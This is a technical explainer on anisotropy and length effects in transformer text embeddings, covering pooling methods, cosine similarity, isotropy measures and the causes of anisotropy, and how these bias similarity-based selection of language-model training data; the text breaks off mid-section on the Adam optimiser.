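# Anisotropy and length effects in transformer embeddings, and how they bias the selection of training examples

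## Text embeddings and how they are used to choose training examples

A text embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a model computes from a piece of text. The usual description, as in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), is that texts with similar meanings should have vectors close together in a space of many dimensions, and texts with different meanings should have vectors far apart, so the distance between two vectors can serve as a proxy for the difference between two texts. Search and clustering tools rely on this, as do people who assemble training data for language models. These people may have millions or billions of texts to choose from, too many to read, so they compare vectors to quickly find texts that resemble a given task, remove near-copies, or keep a varied sample.

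These methods work only to the extent that the distance between vectors measures what users assume it measures. In transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, the vectors of unrelated texts often point in roughly the same direction. This is an instance of anisotropy, the uneven use of directions in a space. In many encoders (models that produce embeddings), longer texts also sit closer to one another than short ones do. Both effects come from how a transformer builds its vectors.

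### From text to token vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google language model on which many later encoders build. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token has a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model adds a vector for the token's position and another for which of two input sentences the token belongs to, since BERT can read a pair at once. The sums then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens, using weights that the layer computes from the vectors themselves.

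A transformer outputs one vector per token, with 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger. These output vectors, also known as hidden states, depend on context. The word "bank" starts with the same vector whether it appears beside "river" or "loan", but ends with a different one in each case. The BERT code in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) returns an output vector for every token of the text and for the special markers the program inserts around it.

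In BERT, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. In GPT-style models, which generate text by predicting the next token, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token's vector reflects only that token, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

### From token vectors to one vector per text

A transformer produces one vector per token, 12 for a 12-token text and 900 for a 900-token text. One way to compare two such texts is to feed both into the model together and have it score their similarity, but this requires a separate run for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way would take about 50 million runs of BERT, or some 65 hours. With one stored vector per sentence, the same search took about five seconds.

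Pooling turns the token vectors into that single vector. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling methods, four of which matter here. In the table, $h_i$ is the last-layer vector of token $i$, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

| Pooling | Text vector | Token weights in a four-token text |
|---|---|---|
| First token | $h_1$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Last token | $h_T$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Plain average (mean pooling) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i h_i$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
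| Position-weighted average | $\sum_i w_i h_i$, with $w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+T}$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

BERT uses first-token pooling. It places a special marker in front of every text and uses the marker's final vector as a summary for classification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues in which other tokens and intermediate layers held useful information that the marker's vector lacked. First-token pooling does not work in a GPT-style model, because every text that starts with the same marker gets the same vector.

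For those models, the natural choice is the vector at the end of the text. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) lists OpenAI's cpt-text and E5-mistral-7b-instruct among the encoders that append an end marker and use its vector, and GritLM-7B and LLM2Vec among those that average the token vectors. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed a position-weighted average as a compromise. It includes every token but gives more weight to later ones, which draw on more of the text.

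No pooling method is best in every setting. In Muennighoff's experiments, the weighted average beat both the plain average and the last token in models trained for similarity. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the last token beat both averages, but in models without such training and with a prompt that asks the model to condense the text into one word. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to data selection in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. For each method, they chose 10,000 training examples by similarity, trained a model on them and averaged its scores on seven tasks. The weighted average scored 46.4, the plain average 45.8 and the end marker 45.4. Each score comes from a single training run, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that any of the three is better.

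Averaging also loses information, because two texts can have the same mean even when their token vectors are spread out quite differently. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a score from 0 to 1, which is high when two texts have close means but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder that starts from BERT and adds similarity training, averaged only 0.018. The paper attributes the improvement to the token vectors within each text lying closer together after such training, so that the mean describes them well. One encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored worse than the model it started from (0.313 against 0.242).

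### Three kinds of encoder

Pooling settles how to combine the token vectors. What they contain in the first place depends on the model's training task.

BERT is a masked language model. It is trained to predict a selected 15 percent of the tokens in a text, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides. This task does not require texts with the same meaning to have nearby vectors. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the first-token vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before further training. Reimers and Gurevych measured how well the cosine similarity of sentence pairs correlates with human ratings of their similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BERT's first-token vector scored 29.19 and the average of its token vectors scored 54.81. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored higher,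 at 61.32.

A generative language model, such as GPT or Llama, learns hidden states that help it predict the next token. Muennighoff found that, without similarity training, GPT-style vectors did much worse than BERT's on similarity benchmarks. After the same similarity training, a GPT-style model with 125 million parameters came close to a BERT of about the same size. People who select data still often use the raw hidden states, which they can get from the model they plan to train without needing a second model. Ivison and colleagues treat using these hidden states as a distinct method from using a separate embedding model.

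That leaves encoders with explicit similarity training. The standard recipe is contrastive: show the model matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and push each pair's similarity above that of mismatched pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, start from a generative model, take the vector of an end marker, and minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{Z},$$

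where $s$ is cosine similarity, $q$ a query, $d^+$ its matching document, $\tau$ a constant that controls how sharply differences count, and $Z$ the sum of the same exponential over the matching pair and the mismatched ones. Similarity training can start from either kind of base model: *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) covers both BERT-style encoders and ones that start from generative models. It helps a great deal. Reimers and Gurevych raised BERT's 54.81 to 74.89 by training on sentence pairs.

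The texts that such an encoder treats as similar still depend on the pairs it was trained on. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* points out that a model trained to match paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its long-form answer, because their wording differs so much.

### Measuring closeness

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

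where $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and $\|a\|$ is the norm, the vector's own length. It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Cosine distance is one minus this. Euclidean distance, $\|a-b\|$, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points.

The two measures can disagree. Take $a=(3,4)$, $b=(4,3)$ and $c=(6,8)$. By Euclidean distance $b$ is much nearer to $a$ than $c$ is, at 1.41 against 5. By cosine $c$ is nearer, since it points in exactly the same direction as $a$ and scores 1, while $b$ scores 0.96. Now rescale all three to norm one. Both $a$ and $c$ become $(0.6, 0.8)$, $b$ becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the disagreement is gone. For unit vectors it can never arise, because

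$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos(a,b).$$

For $a$ and $b$ both sides equal 0.08. A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank any set of candidates in the same order. Users of text embeddings commonly rescale them to norm one, and Reimers and Gurevych found roughly the same results whether they scored sentence pairs by cosine or by Euclidean distance. Rescaling removes differences in norm, but the number of tokens in the text can also affect the vector's direction, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

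The $k$ nearest neighbours of a text are the $k$ items in a collection whose embeddings are closest to its own. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures how far a test question is from a training set by its average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions. Every text has $k$ nearest neighbours, even if nothing in the collection resembles it. The relation also need not be mutual, because a text in a sparse region may have its nearest neighbour in a crowded region, where many other texts are closer to that neighbour.

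A rule can also use a fixed cut-off, such as treating all pairs above 0.95 as duplicates. A cut-off depends on the level of the similarities, whereas neighbour lists depend only on their order. Contrastive training does not determine that level, because a constant added to every $s$ in the loss above cancels between numerator and denominator. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore indicate a close match in one encoder and very little similarity in another.

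### Three uses of similarity in choosing data

Targeted selection looks for examples that resemble a task of interest. The user supplies a small set of target examples (tens or hundreds in the work of Ivison and colleagues), and a program ranks the pool by cosine similarity to each. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a common way to select from these rankings. The program goes through the targets in turn, selecting the most similar remaining example for each, and repeats this until the selection reaches the planned size. This keeps one target with generally high similarities from determining the whole selection.

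Near-duplicate removal uses the same distances to decide which texts to discard. Programs that compare strings of words miss pages that have the same meaning but different wording, but embeddings can catch them. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes the typical rule as removing one of two texts when their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

Diversity selection is meant to spread a limited number of examples over the whole embedding space. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) use a simple version. They group texts so that all members of a group lie within a set distance of one another, then keep the text closest to the centre of each group. This also removes duplicates.

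All three methods assume that distance between embeddings tracks what a model would learn from the texts. Targeted selection assumes that an example near the target will improve the model on the target. Deduplication assumes that a model learns almost nothing new from the second of two close texts, and diversity selection assumes that it learns different things from distant texts.

The evidence for this is mixed. Sam and colleagues clustered a large corpus by embedding and found that texts in the same cluster had more similar losses during training than texts grouped at random. Loss measures a model's error in predicting a text's words. Embeddings from a small language model trained on the same corpus grouped texts with similar losses much better than embeddings from off-the-shelf encoders. But two unrelated texts can be equally hard to predict, so similar losses are only weak evidence that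 a model learns similar things from them.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) more directly compares embedding similarity with gradient-based influence, which uses the model's own parameters to estimate how training on one example would change its loss on another. Across seven models and five tasks, the rank correlation between the two was negligible. When the comparison was only which of two examples matters more, most pairings of different kinds of method agreed more often than chance, but embeddings and gradients never agreed as much as 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The result shows that two common proxies for the value of an example rank the same data very differently. It does not prove the embeddings wrong, because gradient influence is itself an approximation.

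The value of a training example also depends on which model is being trained. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several responses to each instruction and kept the one with the highest probability under the model they were about to train. Models trained on these responses scored up to 13.8 points higher than models trained on responses from the strongest model in the comparison. Embedding distances from a fixed encoder can't account for this dependence, because they are the same whichever model is trained.

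Even where the assumption holds for meaning, the measured distance may also depend on other things. Suppose an encoder adds the same large offset to every text's embedding, so that an embedding is $(x, y, 3)$, with the content in $x$ and $y$. The target is $(1, 0, 3)$. A related text with a large content component is at $(1.6, 1.2, 3)$, and a bland, unrelated one is at $(0, 0.1, 3)$. On content alone, the related text has a cosine of 0.8 with the target and the bland one has a cosine of 0. On the full vectors, the bland text scores higher, 0.95 to 0.93, because almost all of its vector is the offset it shares with the target. If the number of tokens in a text influences how much of its vector is offset and how much is content, the ranking will partly follow length. A targeted selection would then favour texts of certain lengths, a duplicate threshold would flag long texts that are similar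 only in length, and a diversity rule would count short texts as varied because they are short.

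## What anisotropy is and how it is measured

A set of embeddings is isotropic if no direction is special. Researchers define this precisely in two ways that do not always agree. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, calls embeddings isotropic when they point evenly in all directions, so that the cosines of random pairs average 0. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, call embeddings isotropic when they vary equally in every direction around their mean, wherever that mean lies. This means that the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, is a multiple of the identity matrix.

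As a result, the word anisotropy covers two things. One is an offset, where the mean embedding lies far from the origin, so the vectors share a large component along the direction of that mean (the common direction). The imaginary encoder that gave every text a third coordinate of 3 had an offset. The other is an elongated spread, where the embeddings vary much more along some directions than along others. Subtracting the mean removes an offset but does not change an elongated spread, so it matters which of the two a measurement detects.

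### What the average cosine measures

The usual measurement is to draw random pairs of tokens or texts and average their cosines. Suppose $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are embeddings rescaled to norm one, and $m$ is their mean. Multiplying out the squared norm of $m$ gives $n^2$ products. In $n$ of them a vector meets itself, which gives 1, and the rest are the cosines of different vectors. With $\bar c$ for the average cosine over all pairs,

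$$\|m\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}u_i\cdot u_j=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar c .$$

For large $n$, the average cosine is the squared norm of the mean vector, so an average of 0.81 means that the mean has norm 0.9. The average cosine depends only on this norm, so two sets of embeddings with the same mean have the same average cosine even if one is spread evenly in all directions around the mean and the other lies almost on a line.

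*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, a 2026 paper, pairs the average cosine with a mean-norm ratio, which is the norm of the mean vector divided by the average norm. The paper describes the two measures as complementary, but they can give different information only where norms vary, because for unit vectors the ratio is $\|m\|$ and the average cosine is its square. Neither measure is a test for elongation.

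Two small clouds of four points show the problem.

| | Offset cloud | Elongated cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0), (2, 0) | (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) |
| Mean | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Variance of each coordinate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100 and 1 |
| Average cosine | 0.93 | −0.33 |

The offset cloud is perfectly isotropic when measured by its variances, yet its average cosine is close to 1. The elongated cloud has a hundred times more variance in one direction than in the other, but its average cosine does not reflect this. The value of −0.33 comes only from the $1/n$ term, and would be −0.001 with 250 points at each of the four corners.

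The cosine of two embeddings can be judged against the cosines of random directions. In $d$ dimensions, these have mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and so each averages $1/d$ for a random direction. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) uses the same baseline. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036. If embeddings of unrelated texts were spread evenly over all directions, nearly all their cosines would fall between −0.11 and 0.11, and a cosine of 0.3 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

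### Measurements from 2019 to 2026

Transformers are far from this baseline. Ethayarajh measured BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention, by sampling 1,000 word vectors from each layer and averaging the cosines between them. The words came from sentences in similarity benchmarks. GPT-2's average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until the vectors of any two words in layer 12 had almost the same direction. The averages for BERT and ELMo also tended to rise with depth, though BERT's was higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's characters and ignores context, had an average near 0.

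When random words have a high average cosine similarity, other cosines have to be interpreted relative to that average. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that context hardly changes the word's vector, but if random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average from each similarity before interpreting it.

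Newer and larger models still have very high average cosines. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 generative models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters on sentences in ten languages. At the layer where a model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both from 2025, were at 0.99. In four of the five model families, the average rose quickly, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two, which differs from the pattern Ethayarajh saw in GPT-2. The choice of layer can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

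Those figures are for single tokens. For whole texts, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) pools hidden states over the tokens of each question, leaving out the prompt text that all questions share, and compares unrelated questions. The average similarity was 0.79 for Aya-Expanse-8B, about 0.87 for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, 0.91 to 0.93 for three Qwen3.5 models, 0.94 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.98 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For that last model, a related pair can score at most 0.02 above the average unrelated pair.

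Input embeddings look quite different. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined the tables of token vectors that six language models look up before the first layer runs.

| Model | Average cosine | Norm of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

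Multiplying every vector in an embedding table by 100 multiplies the norm of the mean vector by 100 but changes no angle. Shravan uses this norm to measure anisotropy, so the conclusion that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the other models doesn't follow. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is among the less anisotropic models, and SmolLM2 is the clear exception. Qwen3-32B's average cosine of 0.02 is also far below the 0.99 that Holmström and colleagues found in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3-8B, which suggests that most of the offset arises inside the network.

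Similarity training does not guarantee a low baseline either. Tacheny ran six popular encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, 24.5 percent of the human ratings were 0.8 or above. All-mpnet-base gave 17.5 percent of the pairs a cosine that high, while E5-base gave 82.6 percent and GTE-base 84.5 percent. Many of these pairs are related, so the shares don't directly measure anisotropy, but they show that E5 and GTE give high cosines to many pairs that people find only loosely similar.

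### Single coordinates that dominate cosine

An average cosine of 0.9 could come from a small contribution by every coordinate or a huge one by a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated these cases by writing cosine as a sum over coordinates:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one coordinate. The terms were averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each transformer and, for comparison, GloVe and Word2Vec, which both use one fixed vector per word.

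| Model | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the next two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 19.1% |

All four transformers have 768 coordinates, so an equal share for each would be 0.13 percent. Timkey and van Schijndel call the few oversized coordinates rogue dimensions; a more neutral name is dominant dimensions. In the final layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of that one mean is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

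A coordinate that is large but constant would raise every cosine, while most of the differences between pairs would come from the other coordinates. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines on the 767 coordinates left after one deletion explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82 percent after one deletion and 23 percent after three, so the largest coordinate in that layer mostly raises all the cosines, and the next two account for much of the variation between pairs. For Word2Vec and GloVe, deleting one coordinate had almost no effect.

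The influence of these few coordinates matters more for data selection than the average cosine does, because a ranking of neighbours depends on differences between cosines. In these layers, the ranking largely follows one to three of the 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine did not dominate the predictions in the same way.

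The decomposition depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine unchanged but can spread the contribution of one dominant coordinate over hundreds. The embeddings can therefore share a strong common direction even when no single dimension dominates.

### Measures of uneven spread

Measures of elongation use the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance along component $i$, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. The right-hand column of the table gives the value of each measure for the same invented cloud of embeddings in 768 dimensions, where one direction has half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally.

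| Measure | Definition | If spread evenly | Invented cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading share | $p_1$ | 0.0013 | 0.5 |
| Components for 98% of variance | smallest $r$ with $p_1+\dots+p_r\ge 0.98$ | 753 | 738 |
| Participation ratio, $k$ | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 768 | 4.0 |
| IsoScore | $(k-1)/(d-1)$ | 1 | 0.004 |
| Effective rank (entropy version) | $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$ | 768 | 55 |

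This cloud uses 4 dimensions by the participation ratio, 55 by effective rank, and nearly all of them by a count of the dimensions needed to reach 98 percent of the total. The participation ratio squares the shares, so one big share dominates it, while the count mostly reflects how far the small shares extend. A statement that embeddings "use only a few dimensions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

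Rudman and colleagues compute IsoScore by rescaling the list of variances, measuring its distance from a list of ones and converting that distance to a score from 0 to 1. This calculation simplifies to the formula in the table. For unit vectors with mean zero, the average squared cosine of random pairs is $1/k$, where $k$ is the participation ratio. If $k$ is 10, the cosines still average 0, but their standard deviation is 0.32 instead of 0.036.

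In real models, offset and elongation can occur entirely separately. Holmström and colleagues report the average cosine and the number of components needed to account for 98 percent of the variance. The lowest count their method can return is 2.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
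| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |

The hidden states of OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity. After the mean is subtracted, OPT's hidden states still vary along thousands of directions, but nearly all the variance in Qwen3's lies in a plane.

The other 4,094 directions in Qwen3 still carry information. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to tell the ten languages apart. In the middle layers of Qwen3, BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3, it did no better than chance on the leading components but was 96 to 99 percent accurate on the remaining ones. Variance shares show where the vectors differ by the largest amounts, which may not be where they differ in content.

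Rudman and colleagues argue that average cosine does not measure isotropy, because isotropy is a property of the covariance and average cosine changes when the mean shifts. In their tests on BERT, DistilBERT, GPT and GPT-2, IsoScore was below 0.18 for every model and did not fall significantly with depth, contrary to what the trend in average cosine suggests. They also found lower average cosines than earlier work had, and attributed the difference to earlier samples of as few as 1,000 pairs. That explanation is doubtful because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error from 1,000 independent pairs cannot exceed about 0.03. Differences in the text samples seem a more likely cause.

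Their definition is consistent, but anyone who ranks texts by cosine also needs to account for the offset, because it changes the cosines but not IsoScore. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both measures for this reason, using cosine for how well individual vectors separate and IsoScore for how evenly they fill the space.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses another measure, the share of variance in the single coordinate that varies most. If variance were spread evenly across 768 dimensions, this share would be 0.0013. Nine of nineteen encoders exceeded a cut-off of 0.01. Anisotropy has to be measured rather than inferred from how a model was trained, since the nine included E5-Mistral, despite its similarity training, but not multilingual BERT, which has had none.

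### Clusters inside an anisotropic space

All these measures treat the embeddings as one cloud. If the cloud consists of separate clusters, the distances between them can make it look elongated even when each cluster is round. For example, suppose two clusters of equal size in 768 dimensions each have variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are at 20 and −20 on one axis. The total variance is then 401 along that axis and 1 along every other. The participation ratio is about 8 for the whole cloud, compared with 768 for either cluster alone.

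Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that the token vectors of models such as BERT are locally isotropic, even though most of them fall within a narrow cone. They identify isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces inside the cone, and find isotropy at that level. This would help to explain why such models work so well even though nearly all their vectors have high cosines with one another.

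The finding holds better for some models than others. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) divided token vectors into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean and computed a partition score. To get this score, they summed $e^{u\cdot w}$ over all vectors $w$ for each principal direction $u$, then divided the smallest sum by the largest, so a score of 1 means isotropic. BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.010 when they subtracted one overall mean, and to 0.262 with 20 separately centred clusters. RoBERTa's score reached 0.603, while GPT-2's stayed below $10^{-40}$ throughout.

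Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute their disagreement with Cai and colleagues over GPT-2 to the choice of measure. Even after they centred each cluster, GPT-2's vectors lay along a line, which gives random pairs an average cosine near 0, just as in the elongated toy cloud. They are right about cosine, but their own score uses exponentials that depend on the size of the vectors, and Rudman and colleagues found coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector as large as 198. A value of $10^{-40}$ therefore partly reflects scale and should not be read as a degree of elongation.

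### Other phenomena called collapse

Several other effects in neural networks also make vectors more alike, and papers sometimes mention them together with anisotropy.

In a stack of attention layers without the other parts of a transformer, the token vectors of a text converge to a single vector as depth increases. This is called rank collapse, and it differs from anisotropy, which concerns vectors from different texts. Ethayarajh's results show this difference. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than words from different sentences, and in BERT, words from the same sentence generally grew less similar in the upper layers.

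Dimensional collapse can occur in contrastive training, when the embeddings occupy a subspace with fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates and so do not vary at all in some directions. This is the extreme form of an elongated spread, and it can happen even when the mean is zero. It is a more serious loss than the concentration of variance in Qwen3, where the low-variance directions still identified the language almost perfectly.

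In neural collapse, which occurs late in the training of classifiers, each class's final-layer vectors converge to the class mean, and the class means become equidistant. After centring, any two of the $K$ class means have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes. This geometry is nearly the reverse of the one Cai and colleagues describe, because the variation within each cluster disappears and the clusters are evenly arranged.

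Length collapse is a separate effect, in which embeddings become more similar as texts get longer. It cannot be detected from a single average cosine over a corpus, because a corpus of moderately similar texts can have the same average as one that mixes long texts with very high cosines and short texts with low ones.

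## Why transformers produce anisotropic embeddings

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy comes from the task of predicting tokens, the optimiser that updates the model's parameters, or attention. Some of their explanations apply to the table that stores one embedding per token, and others to the hidden states that the layers compute from those embeddings. Data selection methods mostly compare hidden states.

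### Rare tokens and next-token prediction

A language model ends with an output table, which holds an output embedding $e_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by each output embedding and turns the products into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(e_i\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j\cdot h)}.$$

Many models use the same embedding table for input and output, which is called weight tying. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer with weight tying to translate English into German and plotted its embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. By contrast, Word2Vec embeddings and an image classifier's category vectors were spread around the origin.

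The explanation starts from the gradient. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient with respect to each output embedding is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial e_i}=(p_i-\delta_{it})\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each embedding against its gradient. The correct token's embedding therefore moves in the direction of $h$, by an amount proportional to $1-p_t$, and every other embedding moves in the direction of $-h$, by an amount proportional to its own $p_i$.

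A token that makes up one millionth of a corpus is the correct answer in only one of every million predictions, so training mostly moves its embedding away from the hidden states of other tokens' contexts. Other rare tokens' embeddings move away from nearly the same hidden states, so rare tokens' embeddings end up close together. Most of the vocabulary is rare. In the translation data, more than 90 percent of the words each made up less than a thousandth of the text.

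Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a token that never occurs, with all other parameters held fixed. Suppose some direction $v$ satisfies $v\cdot h<0$ for every hidden state $h$. Moving the unused token's embedding further along $v$ always lowers the loss, so the best embedding is infinitely far away. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states equals zero.

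Layer normalisation makes this condition likely. It shifts and rescales each hidden state so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies coordinate $k$ by a learned scale $g_k$ and adds a learned bias $b_k$. Since the coordinates sum to zero before the last two operations, every final hidden state satisfies

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k}=\sum_k\frac{b_k}{g_k}=c.$$

If $c$ is not zero, the vector with coordinates $-c/g_k$ has the same negative product, $-c^2$, with every hidden state. Nothing in training specifically pushes $c$ to exactly zero, so such a vector almost always exists. For tokens that occur only rarely, a further theorem bounds the distance between the best embedding and that of an unused token, under assumptions about the shape of the loss. The bound tightens as the token gets rarer.

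The proof doesn't show how large the effect is. Both tiny and large values of $c$ satisfy its condition, and the push on a rare token weakens as the model learns to give that token a low probability. The argument from layer normalisation also doesn't cover Llama-style models, whose normalisation neither subtracts a mean nor adds a bias.

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) accept that the other tokens all move in the same direction, which they call the common enemy effect, but reject the description of the result as a narrow cone. They argue that the embeddings have shifted together and are almost perfectly isotropic once the mean is subtracted. A round cloud far from the origin also fits inside a narrow cone with its tip at the origin, as the offset cloud of four points did earlier, so a plot of uncentred embeddings cannot show which description is right.

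### The optimiser

A shared push on the rare tokens does not by itself move the mean. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the gradients over the whole vocabulary add up to zero:

$$\sum_i (p_i-\delta_{it})\,h=(1-1)\,h=0.$$

The correct token's embedding moves towards $h$ by exactly as much as all the others together move away. Under plain gradient descent, which subtracts a fixed multiple of each gradient, these updates therefore don't change the mean of the output embeddings, however far the individual embeddings move.

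Most language models are trained with the optimiser Adam instead. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, called the second moment, and divides the parameter's update by its square root, so parameters with small gradients get larger steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moment several times during training in different models and found that it was roughly proportional to token frequency. A linear fit explained 85 percent of the variance on average.

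An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. The model predicts each token with a probability equal to its frequency, and the correct token is A. The Adam column gives the plain step divided by the square root of the frequency, leaving out a constant factor and Adam's averaging of gradients over time.

| Token | Frequency | Plain step, in multiples of $h$ | Adam step, in multiples of $h$ |
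|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.64 | +0.36 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| D | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | −0.55 |

With Adam, the steps no longer cancel, and the mean moves away from $h$. These moves could still cancel over time, and in this example they would if each token came next exactly as often as the model predicts. The mean keeps drifting only if the model's errors consistently go one way. A new model makes such errors because it starts by giving all tokens similar probabilities, which overestimates the rare ones. The rare tokens' embeddings then move away from the average hidden state, and Adam enlarges those steps.

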